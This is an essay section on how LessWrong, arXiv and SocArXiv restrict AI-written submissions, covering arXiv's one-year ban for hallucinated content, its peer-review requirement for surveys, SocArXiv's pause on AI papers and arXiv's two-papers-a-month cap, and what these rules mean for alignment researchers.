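Another objection is that labels will discourage useful automated alignment research. A commenter argued that someone who spent months guiding a model to a good result would then have to persuade people to read something labelled as AI. The people best at this research might be outsiders without the reputation to attract readers. They would then publish elsewhere, and LessWrong would lose the most advanced work of this kind. The commenter suggested alternatives, such as a separate category for users with a record of trustworthy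 model use, who would lose that status if they repeatedly posted slop.

The moderator who answered pointed out that the policy restricts only the wording and lets models do any amount of the research. If a result is good, a human expert can verify it and write it up, or vouch for it. This extra work was small compared with the work it still took to get good alignment research from a model in early 2026. The moderator also thought it over 80% likely that useful, largely automated research would come first from the AI laboratories, which have little trouble finding readers. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, published soon afterwards, fits that prediction.

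The commenter also thought the moderators exaggerated the danger. He counted about 12 posts that they had rejected by hand for model writing over six months, while 507 posts had appeared in February 2026 alone. But software had made the vast majority of such rejections, so his count is weak evidence of what readers would see without the rule.

I find the moderators' reply stronger for now, and it gets weaker as models improve.

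If agents could easily produce sound results, most of the work left would be for experts to check and rewrite them, and a rule requiring human wording would delay work that readers could use.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv doesn't ask authors to separate a model's words from their own. It requires them to report any significant use of a model and doesn't accept a model as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

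In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced a penalty for authors who clearly hadn't checked a model's output. To impose it, arXiv moderators need "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in the words of arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Maruccia (2026), in the technology site TechSpot, also lists offers to make changes and phrases such as "here is a summary". The examples don't include prose that merely sounds like a chatbot's, so a careful author who writes that way is unlikely to be penalized.

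According to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, a moderator flags the paper, and the chair of that section of arXiv must confirm the evidence before imposing a penalty. A single offence brings a one-year ban. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept each of the author's papers before arXiv will post it. Authors can appeal, and Maruccia says they can do so before the ban becomes final.

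The condition that follows the ban could harm an alignment researcher more than the ban itself. People post preprints mainly so that others can read their work months before a conference decides on it, and a banned author loses that advantage even after the year ends.

The need for a second opinion and an appeal is real, because reference checkers wrongly flag many genuine works.

Critics doubt that arXiv has enough time to confirm each case. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts approved of the ban but thought it might be impossible to police at scale. One of them, Richardson, raised the same concern about plagiarism and nonsensical text in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026). He also pointed out that arXiv's mission is to share research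 quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

A rough calculation supports the concern. GPTZero reported hallucinated references in 1.1% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers it scanned. At the same rate, about 440 of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would qualify for the penalty. A moderator and a section chair would have to handle each one, and some would lead to an appeal.

Critics also point out that the ban catches only careless authors, but arXiv has reasons to want to catch them. Its scientific director has said that the penalty is largely meant to stop people from repeatedly submitting egregious papers. Dietterich argues that an author who leaves such obvious traces probably didn't check the rest of the paper either, so readers can't rely on any of it.

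However, authors can run a reference checker and search for leftover comments before submitting, without reading the argument. There would then be fewer invented references, which would help readers who look up references. But a clean reference list would no longer suggest that the author had read the paper, and false claims with real citations would get through as easily as before.

### Restrictions on kinds of paper and subjects

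In October 2025 arXiv began asking for proof of peer review before accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and it will probably reject papers without it. 404 Media reports that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules more than a new policy. According to The Decoder, arXiv made the change because review articles used to be rare and of high quality, but many recent ones were little more than annotated bibliographies, which a model can produce easily.

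This rule, like the condition that follows a ban, requires an expert to read the argument before the paper appears on arXiv, but it applies to every author. arXiv relies on outside reviewers to do the reading, and acceptance depends partly on luck, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed. The rule can reduce the number of empty surveys and opinion pieces, but careful authors of conceptual alignment work have to wait just as long as careless ones. An author can try to avoid the wait by adding a small experiment to an opinion piece and submitting it as a research paper.

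SocArXiv went further by turning away new papers on AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). These included papers that tested AI models, proposed new ones or theorised about AI's future, though moderators accepted some empirical social science about AI case by case. They wanted to relieve the pressure on volunteers, encourage authors to publish elsewhere and gain time to write the AI policy that SocArXiv released in March 2026.

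The pause would have covered most alignment papers, including those whose authors never used a language model, but not a model-written paper about housing or voting. Restricting submissions by subject can shorten a queue quickly but does little to separate sound work from unsound.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month. Before that, moderators limited individual authors at their own discretion. Nobody may have more than three active submissions at a time, a cap that The Insider dates to 2024. Boboris presents the monthly limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

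According to Gault, arXiv had seen an increase in papers of narrow scope, single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI. The monthly submission limit gives authors a reason to combine split papers and drop the weakest. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Papers that the author deletes before publication don't count, and neither do those still on hold from the month before.

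A paper counts only towards the submission limit of the person who uploads it. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around this by having different co-authors submit. He also wondered whether the limit applied to revised versions. arXiv has a separate rule for revisions, which allows one replacement per week after the fifth version.

The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether the limit works. Suppose that in a typical month 36,000 papers come from people who upload one or two, and 4,000 come from 800 people who upload five each. The limit cuts the 4,000 to 1,600 but the total by only 6%, which a few months of growth would hide. If each paper from the 800 takes three times as long to moderate as an ordinary one, the limit saves 15% of moderators' time. Dietterich complained that a small group takes up a disproportionate share of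 this time, so counts of support tickets, rejections and delayed papers would be a better test.

Avasthi objects that arXiv used to restrain only the rare author who far exceeded the natural limit on output, and has now replaced that limit with a rule for everyone, based on how much time volunteers have. A productive researcher with three good papers in a month has to hold one back. A supervisor who uploads for a whole group will reach the limit sooner. Students can submit their own work, but a new author needs an endorsement first.

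An author who occasionally exceeds the limit faces a short delay, because the third paper can go up the next month. In the meantime, the author can post it on a personal site or a forum. The limit is a more serious obstacle for someone whose agents produce sound results every week. arXiv would have to read the papers to distinguish this person from someone whose agents produce slop, and it is trying to reduce that work.

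The limit may also change which papers people submit. An author with two new positive results and a short report of a failed replication will probably not submit the replication, because it brings less credit. Yet in Greenberg's case from medicine, a few neglected negative results could have corrected the field.
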